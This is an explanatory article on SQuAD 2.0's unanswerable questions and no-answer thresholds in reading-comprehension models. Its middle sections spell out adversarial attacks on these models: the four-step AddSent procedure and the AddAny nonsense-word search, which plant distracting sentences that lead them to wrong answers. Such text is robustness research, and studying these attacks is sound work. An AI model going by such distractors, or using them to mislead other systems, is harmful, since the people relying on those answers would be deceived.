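# Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and the tuning of no-answer thresholds

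## Reading comprehension when every question had an answer (2016–2017)

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given text. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, became one of the most widely used tests of it. At first, the dataset held only questions that the accompanying paragraph answered. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph did not answer, written by crowdworkers to look answerable. A system now had to return either a piece of the paragraph or nothing. Most systems computed a score for each question, higher when the paragraph seemed to hold no answer, and returned nothing if the score exceeded a cut-off called the no-answer threshold. They took most of their methods from the earlier task, in which returning nothing was never correct.

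### Copying an answer from the passage

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph. The workers highlighted the shortest part of the paragraph that answered each question. One paragraph describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". A worker asked, "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted "gravity".

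Extractive question answering means answering a question by copying a stretch of text, called a span, from a given passage. The first and last words are enough to identify a span. The example takes slightly more than word matching, since a reader has to see that "under" introduces a cause and not a place. To encourage questions like this, the collection page disabled copy and paste and reminded workers to use their own words.

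SQuAD 1.1, the version most systems used, has 107,785 questions. Builders trained their systems on 87,599 of them and chose settings on a development set of 10,570. Stanford kept a further test set hidden and ran submitted programs on it. At least two additional workers answered each development and test question. Unlike the systems, they could leave a question blank, and at least one of them did so for 2.6% of the questions, so the guarantee of an answer was not quite perfect even then.

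### From word scores to a span

A 120-word paragraph contains 7,260 possible spans. In *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, Wang and Jiang (2016) compared two ways of choosing an answer from a paragraph. Their first model picked the answer's words one at a time, and the words did not have to be adjacent. Their second predicted only where the answer starts and ends, and took everything in between. The second model gave exactly the right answer on 61.1% of development questions, compared with 54.4% for the first. Most neural systems of the period also predicted a start and an end.

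BiDAF, the system that Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, built, is typical. Its network reads question and passage together and represents each passage word as a list of numbers, which reflect the word, its surroundings and its relation to the question. From that list the network computes one score for the word as the start of the answer and another for the word as its end. The scores can be any numbers at all, so a softmax turns them into probabilities. For word *i* of a passage of *n* words with scores s₁ to sₙ,

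p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Take a passage of only three words, "falls under gravity", with invented scores:

| Word | Start score | Start probability | End score | End probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| under | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.02 |
| gravity | 3 | 0.84 | 4 | 0.96 |

The probability of a span is the start probability of its first word times the end probability of its last. "Gravity" alone gets about 0.81, "under gravity" 0.11 and all three words 0.04, so the system returns "gravity". It considers only spans whose last word does not come before their first. Wang and Jiang also capped span length at 15 words, which improved results. Training adjusts the system's weights to reduce −log p(true start) − log p(true end), averaged over the training questions.

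The softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the words of the passage and reserves none for the case where no word is right, so the model always picks some span. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 5 from every score in the table leaves them unchanged. A passage in which every word fits the question badly, but one fits slightly less badly than the rest, can therefore produce the same 0.81 as a passage that plainly states the answer. The probability measures how a span compares with others in the same passage and gives no information about whether the passage answers the question.

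### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It treats the two answers as unordered bags of words and combines precision, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the system found:

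F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which one person highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". The longer answer has four words once "the" is removed. If it is the reference, a system that returns "monsoon trough" has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/4, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, while its EM is 0. When a question has several references, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

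The human score on Stanford's leaderboard for SQuAD 1.1 is 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1. People fell short of 100 mostly because they disagreed about where an answer stops. The first baseline, a logistic regression over hand-built features, reached 51.0 F1. BiDAF reached 77.3, and 81.1 as an ensemble, a group of separately trained copies whose confidence scores are added up. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) reported in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* that more than 17 teams had entered by April 2017. Within months, the best F1 was 84.7.

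### What the guarantee allowed

In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) suspected that such a score did not require much reading. They described a rule that picks a span of the type the question asks for, close to words from the question. One of their examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage opens by saying that building went on in numerous palaces and churches, then lists some with their dates, including "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". A careful reader would connect the two sentences, but the rule can find the answer just by picking the date next to the church's name.

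They then built a simple network, FastQA, along these lines. It left out the complex layer that other systems used to compare question and passage word by word. Instead, it gave each passage word two features, one marking whether the word also occurs in the question and one giving a softer, weighted version of the same match. The first feature alone raised a basic network's F1 on the development set from 58.2 to 71.8. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test set, compared with 77.3 for BiDAF.

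Weissenborn and colleagues also checked some of FastQA's answers by hand. The rule covered about 44 of 50 correct answers, which proves little by itself, since a correct answer is usually of the right type and near the right words. The mistakes are better evidence, because about 35 of 55 came directly from applying the rule where it did not hold. Asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, the system returned the date of the record high, which was in the same sentence. The more complex model in *Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering* (2016) made similar mistakes. Most of its wrong answers were of the right type, as when it named the two men who financed Tesla's lighting company as the designers of the lighting systems.

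*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) traced this behaviour to the dataset. When the paragraph is certain to contain an answer, a system can select the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the text supports it as an answer. If a paragraph contains only one date and the question begins with "when", that date is the right answer regardless of the sentence around it.

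### One added sentence

A direct way to test the suspicion is to add a second candidate answer to the paragraph that looks related but is wrong. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the end of the paragraph without changing the question or its answer. Their main procedure, AddSent, builds this sentence from the question. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

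1. Change the meaning of the question. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the true one, from a fixed list covering 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
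4. Have five crowdworkers correct the language, and have three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or that would really answer the question.

AddSent tries up to five approved sentences per question on the system and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. A milder version, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random, without testing it on the system. In Hugging Face's *squad adversarial*, a public copy of the data, the sentence added for a question about the day of the Super Bowl gives the date of a "Champ Bowl".

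Jia and Liang ran sixteen published models, including Wang and Jiang's Match-LSTM, on 1,000 questions from the development set. ReasoNet scored highest on the unaltered paragraphs, and Mnemonic Reader scored highest on the altered ones.

| F1 | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| BiDAF (single) | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
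| Match-LSTM (single) | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The main result is the models' fall from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent, but AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison with people. AddSent takes the worst of up to five attempts, and because people make occasional mistakes, they are more likely to make a mistake on at least one of five attempts than on a single attempt. Under AddOneSent, which adds a single random sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29.

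As suspected, when the four main models (Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each single and as an ensemble) got a question wrong that they had first answered correctly, the new answer lay in the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Models did better when the question was short or repeated a run of words from the original paragraph. Changing one word in a short question can leave the added sentence with too little in common with the original question to mislead the model.

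Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. Earlier work on image recognition had found the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in which a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice changes the model's output. In text, changing one word can completely change a sentence's meaning, but these models responded as if the meaning were the same. They treated "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as an answer to a question about where Tesla moved in 1880.

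The misleading text did not need to be grammatical either. AddAny, a stronger attack, searches for ten words in any order that mislead a particular model, and it lowered the four main models' average F1 to 6.7. In an example from Jia and Liang's talk slides, BiDAF answers the Tesla question with "medical", a word from the string "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move".

To test whether training could fix this weakness, Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with raw AddSent sentences mixed into its data, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the front of the paragraph and drew the fake answers from a new list, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject fake answers from the old list. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*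 (2018) got better results with more varied training sentences, reporting a 36.5% increase in F1 across several kinds of attack, with no loss on ordinary questions.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complained that papers kept citing the 2017 results as if they held for current systems. ReasoNet had scored 39 under AddSent, while BERT-Base (2018) scored 64 and XLNet-Base (2019) scored 69. Both newer models were trained on large amounts of ordinary text before being trained on SQuAD. The gap between original and altered paragraphs had shrunk from 42 points to 20. Changes not designed to mislead do far less harm. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD paragraphs with versions written by Wikipedia editors, and no model of the BERT family lost more than about 3% of its F1.

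Well-made distractors still have some effect on language models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points on multi-step questions when four of the supplied paragraphs were plausible but misleading. *EXCISE* (2026) used medical questions that contain a distracting sentence. Blocking that sentence changed the models' answers on 31–42% of questions, compared with 8–10% for an ordinary sentence from the case.

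The 2017 experiment is only indirect evidence about missing answers, though, because every paragraph still contained the true answer. It tested whether a system could pick the right span over a wrong one, and a system might learn to do that without being able to tell when no span was right. An example in Jia and Liang's slides comes close to this harder case. It pairs a question about the year after which the number of new Huguenot colonists declined with only the distracting sentence, which gives 1675 as the year for old Acadian colonists. The correct response is no answer, which none of the sixteen models could give. When Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang needed unanswerable questions a year later, one method they tried was to apply the same word swaps to the questions and leave the paragraphs unchanged.

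## The first systems that could return no answer (2017)

Older kinds of question answering already allowed for missing answers. In 2001 the organisers of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology, stopped guaranteeing that their documents held an answer to every question. Systems could respond "NIL", according to Ellen Voorhees's overview in NIST's *Proceedings*. *WikiQA* (2015), a dataset for choosing the sentence that answers a question, included questions for which no sentence was correct. The neural systems built for SQuAD had no such option until 2017, when two groups of researchers added one. One group wanted to fill in a database of facts from single sentences, which often do not state the fact needed, and the other wanted to search whole documents, where most paragraphs do not answer the question.

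### Why the existing scores were not enough

One possible way to return no answer was to leave the network unchanged and discard its best span whenever that span looked weak. This required a number that measured the weakness. The span's probability was unsuitable because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. The raw scores themselves seem more promising, since a passage without an answer might receive low scores throughout. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (Clark and Gardner, 2017) tested them by running a network similar to BiDAF on several paragraphs separately, adding the start and end scores of each span, and taking the span with the highest total in any paragraph. The results could be very poor. For the question "Who was Warsz?", the network scored "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", from a paragraph about people born in Warsaw, higher than "nobleman",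 from a paragraph about Warsz. For a question about how many tree species are in the rainforest, it scored 1,160,000, an area in square miles, higher than the correct 1,100.

Clark and Gardner suggest two causes. First, training adjusts the probabilities but doesn't fix the overall level of the raw scores, so all the scores in one paragraph can be higher than those in another for reasons unrelated to the question. Second, a network trained only on passages that contain answers may choose any name in response to a "who" question, and nothing in its training lowers its confidence when the name comes from an irrelevant passage.

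Raw scores can still be useful. Clark and Gardner's unmodified network improved on one set of trivia questions as they gave it more paragraphs, although on SQuAD articles it began to get worse after two. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that in language models, higher scores reflect more evidence gathered in training, even when the probabilities are the same. For example, the softmax turns the score pairs (20, 18) and (30, 28) into the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12. In the paper's view, training still limits the level of the scores in practice. That may be true on average, but both pairs give the same training loss, so a system that has to compare passages by the level of their scores needs something to fix that level.

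### A fixed score for no answer

Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, added a single number to the BiDAF network as a fixed point of comparison. They were working on relation extraction, which means finding facts such as a person's spouse or occupation in text. With crowdworkers' help, they turned 120 types of fact into 1,192 question templates, such as "Who is X married to?", and had the network look for the answer in one sentence. Many sentences about a person do not mention a spouse, so the network needed a way to return no answer.

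The number they added, *b*, acts as the score of an imaginary extra word. The network appends it to the list of start scores and again to the list of end scores before applying the softmax. Training sets *b* along with the network's other weights, and from then on it is the same for every question. With start scores s and end scores g, the probability of no answer is the probability that the extra word is the start, times the probability that it is the end:

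p(no answer) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) × exp(b) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)).

The probability of a span is still its start probability times its end probability, but both denominators now include exp(b). The system abstains if the no-answer option is more probable than the best span.

Suppose a three-word sentence has start scores of 3, 1 and 0, end scores of 0, 3 and 1, and *b* is 2. The best span is the first two words. Lowering every word's score by 2 while leaving *b* alone reverses the decision:

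| | Start probability of first word | End probability of second word | Best span | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.415 | 0.056 | Returns the span |
| Word scores lowered by 2 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.066 | 0.485 | Abstains |

Without *b*, the span would have a probability of 0.712 in both rows. The two probabilities being compared have the same denominators, so the system returns the span only if its start and end scores add up to more than 2*b*. Here the total falls from 6 to 2, and 2*b* is 4. In effect, *b* is a threshold on the raw scores. The network trains with *b* in place, so the scores settle at a level where the comparison is useful.

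Levy and colleagues also describe a separate threshold, p_min, which the user sets after training. The system abstains if its best span has a probability below p_min. A p_min of 0.5 would withhold even the span in the first row, which has a probability of 0.415. The value of *b* suits the mixture of examples in training, half of which had no answer, but a user who minds wrong answers more than missing ones can raise p_min without retraining the network. Levy and colleagues varied p_min to show how precision, here the share of returned answers that were right, changed with recall, the share of answerable questions that the system got right. F1 combines these two figures over the whole test set, so a correct abstention does not directly raise it, but an answer to an unanswerable question lowers precision. The system scored about 90 on people and things absent from its training data, and at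 best 41 on types of fact absent from that data.

Rajpurkar and colleagues later called this network BiDAF-No-Answer. Some language models now use a similar device for a different purpose. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card describes a learned number in the softmax of each attention head, which controls how much the model draws on each word of its input. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports the same addition in MiMo-V2-Flash. The learned number allows a head to draw on no word at all, but does not make the model abstain.

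### A score computed from the passage

Since *b* is the same for every question, BiDAF-No-Answer can respond to an irrelevant passage only by lowering the scores of its words. Clark and Gardner had their network compute a new no-answer score, *z*, for each question and paragraph. To get *z*, it carries out four further steps on the lists of numbers that represent the paragraph's words:

1. It averages the words' lists, giving each word a weight equal to its start probability.
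2. It takes a second average in the same way, using the end probabilities and the lists behind the end scores.
3. It takes a third average from an earlier layer, with weights that it learns separately.
4. It joins the three averages and passes them through a small network with 80 hidden units, whose only output is *z*.

The first two averages mostly describe the words the network would choose as its answer, while the third can draw on any part of the paragraph. So if the most likely answer to "Who was Warsz?" is a name in a sentence about somebody else, the small network has information about both the name and the text around it, and it can learn to produce a high *z*.

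Ordinary training treats the start and the end as two separate choices. To let *z* compete with whole spans, Clark and Gardner combined them. If the true answer starts at word *k* and ends at word *m*, multiplying the two softmax probabilities gives

exp(sₖ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) × exp(gₘ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ) = exp(sₖ + gₘ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(sᵢ + gⱼ).

The right-hand side is one softmax over every pair of a start and an end. Adding *z* as one more option gives the joint loss, the quantity that training reduces:

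loss = −log [ ((1 − δ) exp(z) + δ exp(sₖ + gₘ)) / (exp(z) + Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(sᵢ + gⱼ)) ].

Here δ is 1 if the paragraph contains an answer and 0 otherwise. Training raises the true span's score relative to *z* and all other spans when there is an answer, and raises *z* relative to every span when there is none. The 2017 version of the paper prints the exponent as the product of the start and end scores. The published version, Clark and Gardner (2018), correctly prints the sum, since multiplying exponentials adds their exponents.

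With the scores from the earlier example and a *z* of 4, the best span has a probability of 0.649 and no answer has 0.088. After every word score drops by 2, the probabilities are 0.114 and 0.840. The decisions are the same as before, because the span's score now has to exceed *z* instead of 2b, and both equal 4. The probabilities are easier to interpret, though, because the joint loss has a single no-answer option and gives no probability to combinations with only a real start or only a real end. In Levy and colleagues' version, such combinations receive about 36% of the probability in the first row, even though the system can never return them.

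When *z* is computed from the paragraph, adding the same constant to *z* and to the total score of every span leaves the joint loss unchanged, so the general level of the scores can drift again. This doesn't affect whether a system answers from a single paragraph, because that depends only on the difference between the best span's score and *z*. The drift becomes a problem when the system compares spans from different paragraphs, which was Clark and Gardner's main aim. They found the no-answer option only moderately effective for this. Another method applied one softmax across several paragraphs from the same article during training, which forced the scores to be comparable. It was the only method whose F1 on SQuAD articles did not fall as the number of paragraphs grew, and it reached 72.4 with 15 paragraphs.

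Training with the no-answer option barely affected how well the network chose spans. On the original SQuAD task, where the system receives the right paragraph, development F1 fell from 80.8 to 80.7. Rajpurkar and colleagues used this version in their own experiments under the name DocQA.

### Mismatched questions and passages

Both systems needed unanswerable questions to learn from. Few existed for extractive question answering, apart from a small number that arose while crowdworkers were writing NewsQA, a dataset about news articles. Both groups therefore used programs to pair existing questions with the wrong text.

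Levy and colleagues' program paired questions about one fact with sentences that stated a different fact about the same person or thing. For example, it paired "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence calling her a politician and the Chancellor of Germany. The program kept a pair only if the sentence did not contain the known answer, and it produced more than 2 million pairs. Clark and Gardner ranked the paragraphs of each SQuAD article by the words they shared with the question, giving rarer words more weight, and sampled from the top four. Those that did not contain the answer became the unanswerable cases. This method needs no new writing, but it can mislabel a paragraph that gives the answer in different words.

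Most of these pairs were easy to recognise as unanswerable. Levy and colleagues read 40 of theirs and found that only 14 (35%) contained a distractor, a wrong answer of the right type. One such pair combines a question about who John McCain is married to with a sentence saying that he chose Sarah Palin as his running mate. In the other 26, the sentence had no span of the right type, which was enough reason for a system to abstain. The network wrongly answered 2 of the 14 pairs with distractors and 1 of the other 26. These numbers are too small to show how much harder the pairs with distractors were.

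In a larger test, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, took answerable examples from Levy and colleagues' test set and changed each question to ask for the same type of fact about someone or something else. For instance, a sentence naming Angela Merkel's husband could be paired with a question about another person's spouse. Every example therefore contained a span of the right type, but the correct response was always to abstain. The network that scored about 90 F1 on the ordinary test abstained on only 2% of these examples.

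The training data explain much of this failure. In Levy and colleagues' mismatched pairs, the sentence always mentioned the person or thing in the question, so the network never had to check who or what a fact was about. When Mitchell and Riedel replaced half of the unanswerable training examples with harder ones like those in their test, the network abstained on 73%. Training it instead on SQuAD, with unanswerable examples made by deleting the sentences that contained the answer, raised the figure to 83%. Mitchell and Riedel attribute the increase to the remaining text, which often still contains wrong answers of the right type.

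A system can also do well on a test like this by abstaining too often, and Mitchell and Riedel's last experiment shows how misleading the figure can be on its own. They put a dummy word, "NoAnswerFound", at the front of every passage and made it the correct answer whenever there was no real one. They could then train the ordinary BiDAF and FastQA, a simple network by Weissenborn and colleagues, without changing either. The table compares these two models with BiDAF-No-Answer after similar training on SQuAD. The first three columns of results come from Levy and colleagues' test on new types of fact.

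| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Abstained on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 44% | 41% | 43 | 83% |
| BiDAF with dummy word | 40% | 34% | 37 | 82% |
| FastQA with dummy word | 49% | 19% | 28 | 99% |

FastQA was almost perfect on the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 19% of the answerable ones. It has a feature that marks words shared with the question, and Mitchell and Riedel suggest this may have helped it detect when a sentence was about the wrong person or thing. Its low score on answerable questions suggests that part of its success came from a general tendency to abstain.

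Clark and Gardner's program could pair a question only with paragraphs from one article, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the closest match was often not very relevant to the question. When they trained and tested the strongest version of DocQA on SQuAD with unanswerable pairs made this way, it scored 83.0 F1. It scored 89.6 with questions altered by Jia and Liang's word swaps, but 67.6 on the development set of SQuAD 2.0, where people had written the unanswerable questions.

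## How the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 were written (2018)

Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted unanswerable questions that were harder to recognise than automatically generated ones, so they paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 of them about paragraphs already in SQuAD.

One paragraph, about the Endangered Species Act, mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph does not name the treaty, but a system that looks for a legal-sounding name near "1937" will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

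### Two requirements

Each unanswerable question had to meet two requirements, each meant to block a shortcut. First, the question had to be relevant to the paragraph. If unanswerable questions shared few words with their paragraphs, a system could detect them by counting the words in common. Simple word matching had already done well at choosing the sentence that answers a question in an older dataset.

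Second, the paragraph had to contain a plausible but wrong answer, meaning a span of the type the question asks for. For example, a question about which company started in 1992 needs a paragraph that mentions some company. Otherwise, a model could correctly abstain just by checking for a span of the right type, as it could for most of Levy and colleagues' pairs.

NewsQA had some unplanned unanswerable questions because its workers saw only a summary of each article. These could not replace questions deliberately written to be unanswerable, because they made up only 9.5% of the questions, too few for a large dataset, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some had the wrong label.

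### What the workers did

Each task covered a whole Wikipedia article from SQuAD. The sample instructions are for an article of 25 paragraphs, with an estimated working time of 3.2 hours. Workers earned $10.50 an hour and had about seven minutes per paragraph. For each one, they did the following:

1. They read the paragraph and some of the answerable questions that SQuAD already had for it.
2. They wrote up to five questions about the same people, places or things that were impossible to answer from the paragraph alone.
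3. For each question, they highlighted a plausible answer in the paragraph.

The tutorial showed workers how to make a new question by altering an old one. It started with "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" and replaced the organisation with "the local government", a phrase that also occurs in the passage. The passage doesn't say what decentralisation is according to the local government, but it does contain the Programme's description, which serves as the plausible answer.

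Many workers seem to have followed this example. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019) looked for pairs in which the answer to an answerable question was the same span as the plausible answer to an unanswerable one. In one pair, "What organization runs the public schools in Victoria?" has the answer "Victoria Department of Education", and the unanswerable version asks about "the waste management". Their 20,240 pairs cover about 41% of the unanswerable questions in the public data. The two questions in a pair differed by an average of 3.5 edits, presumably counted in words. That average is somewhat low because Zhu and colleagues kept the closest match when several questions shared a span. The true share of altered questions may be higher than 41%, since a worker could alter a question and highlight a different span.

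After collection, Rajpurkar and colleagues discarded questions from any worker who had written 25 or fewer on an article, since people who misunderstood the task tended to give up early. Applying the same rule to the older answerable questions removed 778 from the training data. The rule selected for persistence, though, so it could keep workers who finished an article but made mistakes.

SQuAD 2.0 kept SQuAD's division of articles into training, development and test sets. It dropped articles without unanswerable questions from the development and test sets, but kept all 442 articles in the training set, although only 285 had such questions. Unanswerable questions therefore make up a smaller share of the training set than of the other two.

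| | Answerable | Unanswerable | Share unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 86,821 | 43,498 | 33% |
| Development | 5,928 | 5,945 | 50% |
| Test | 4,530 | 4,332 | 49% |

### "Adversarial" without a model

Rajpurkar and colleagues describe the questions as written "adversarially". The workers tried to make unanswerable questions look answerable, but they never saw how a system responded to them. The word therefore has a weaker meaning here than in Jia and Liang's AddSent, which chose its sentences by testing them on a system.

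*Beat the AI* (2020) describes a stricter procedure. A worker writes a question with an answer in the passage, and a model immediately tries to answer it. If the model's answer overlaps with the worker's by more than 40% F1, the worker has to try again. Only questions that pass this test go on to the next check. These questions are certain to be hard for that model, but they may depend on its particular weaknesses. SQuAD 2.0 avoids that dependence, but many of its questions turned out to be easy.

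### Seven kinds of question

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen "unanswerable" questions that the workers had written for the development set and sorted them into seven categories.

| Category | Content of the paragraph | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Several hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" | 9% |
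| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction allowed rainforest to spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" | 20% |
| Entity swap | A projection of sea level from the Third Assessment Report | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" | 21% |
| Mutual exclusion | BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" | 15% |
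| Impossible condition | Union forces left Jacksonville, then returned and held it until the war ended | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" | 4% |
| Other neutral | Researchers concluded that *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" | 24% |
| Answerable | The paragraph does contain an answer | | 7% |

Entity swaps include changes to numbers and dates. Entity swaps and antonyms are the changes that Jia and Liang's program could make, and together they account for 41% of the sample. Most of the other questions required a human writer or a more capable program.

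*SQuAD2-CR* (Lee, Hwang and Cho, 2020) reports a different mix from a much larger count, in which three annotators labeled the cause of unanswerability for 16,403 questions. Among the 3,106 from the development set, 44% were entity or number swaps, 16% were negations, and only 12% were "no information", a class that combines impossible conditions with the other neutral cases. Those two categories made up 28% of the smaller sample, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Where possible, Lee and colleagues showed their annotators which words differed from a matching answerable question, and this may have encouraged them to choose a swap. They merged the two categories because annotators often disagreed about which one applied, so the boundaries are not very firm.

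The categories also mix two reasons for abstaining. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, argues that every category except the answerable one involves an invalid premise. That fits the question about BSkyB, which conflicts with the text by assuming that the company gave something away unconditionally. It fits "Who discovered Y. pestis?" badly, because somebody did discover the bacterium and the paragraph just leaves out the name. SQuAD 2.0 gives both questions the same label and the same empty answer.

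### Wrong labels

The 7% of sampled questions that did have an answer are errors in the dataset, and a system that answers one of them correctly gets no credit. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, read 230 unanswerable questions from the same development set and judged 10.9% of them answerable. With samples this small, the two figures are compatible. About half of the questions are labelled unanswerable, so if the test set is similar, a reader who made no mistakes would still lose between 3 and 5 points of F1.

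Some disagreement is probably unavoidable, because the paragraph "alone" is not a precise limit. Davis points out that many American readers of the Jacksonville paragraph could say which war the Battle of Olustee belonged to, even if the text did not name it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that some SQuAD passages were also hard to interpret without the article's title, which the newer detection method it examined did not receive. It reviewed 100 of the method's errors, half on SQuAD and half on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. Wrong labels explained 26% of the errors, mostly on Natural Questions.

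### How well people did

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired more crowdworkers to answer every question in the development and test sets. For each paragraph, these workers saw all the questions in a shuffled list and either highlighted an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. They knew each paragraph would probably have both answerable and unanswerable questions. The suggested time was one minute per question, and the pay was again $10.50 an hour.

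Each question received 4.8 answers on average, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. Ties were broken in favor of answering over abstaining, and of shorter answers over longer ones. Human performance on the test set was 86.9 EM and 89.5 F1.

This score is neither the best people can do nor what a typical person would get. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so a single worker would probably have scored lower. The shuffled list may also have helped. A worker who saw the questions about Victoria's public schools and its waste management together could guess that one was an altered copy of the other, whereas a system received one question at a time. Mediocre pay may have lowered the score, as Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues suggest in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), and people also lost points on questions with wrong labels.

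### The first systems

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained three systems on the new data: BiDAF-No-Answer, DocQA, and DocQA with ELMo. ELMo represents each word according to its context, using a model trained beforehand on a large amount of ordinary text. They tuned a separate no-answer threshold for each system on the development set.

| Test F1 | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 |
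| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 |

The best system's score fell by 19.5 points, leaving it only 17.4 points above the 48.9 that a system would score by never answering. DocQA's lead over BiDAF-No-Answer shrank from 3.7 points to 0.2, so being better at finding answers helped little with the new task.

The gap between people and the best system grew from 5.4 points on SQuAD 1.1 to 23.2 on SQuAD 2.0. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the human score on SQuAD 1.1 came from one person's answers instead of a vote. With Jia and Liang's human score of 92.6, which came from a majority vote of three, the old gap would be about 7 points, still less than a third of the new one.

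To check whether the low scores meant only that these systems struggled with any unanswerable questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues built two comparison sets with automatically generated ones. One set used Clark and Gardner's mismatched paragraphs, and the other used Jia and Liang's word swaps. They trained each system separately on each set, using automatic questions only for the 285 articles that also had handwritten ones. All three tests contained the same answerable questions and roughly as many unanswerable ones.

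| Development F1 | Mismatched paragraphs | Word swaps | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best system scored at least 15 points lower on the handwritten questions than on either set of automatically generated ones. Wrong labels could explain only a few of those points, and unfamiliarity could not explain the rest, because the systems had trained on questions of the same kind.

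The word swaps were especially easy. DocQA with ELMo is unlikely to have scored much above its SQuAD 1.1 result of 85.8 on the answerable half, so to average 89.6 it must have abstained on about 93% of the swapped questions. On SQuAD 2.0, according to Lee and colleagues, it abstained on 71.0% of the unanswerable questions. Its F1 on the answerable ones must then have been about 64, far below 85.8. The new questions therefore led the system both to answer many questions it should have abstained on and to withhold or get wrong many answers it might otherwise have found.

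People's swaps may have been harder partly because of the words they chose. Lee and colleagues observe that workers usually replaced a name with another from the same paragraph, as in the tutorial. Every word of the question can then match something in the text, and a system has to detect that the words belong to different facts. Jia and Liang's rules pick a similar word from a general vocabulary, and that word often does not occur in the paragraph.

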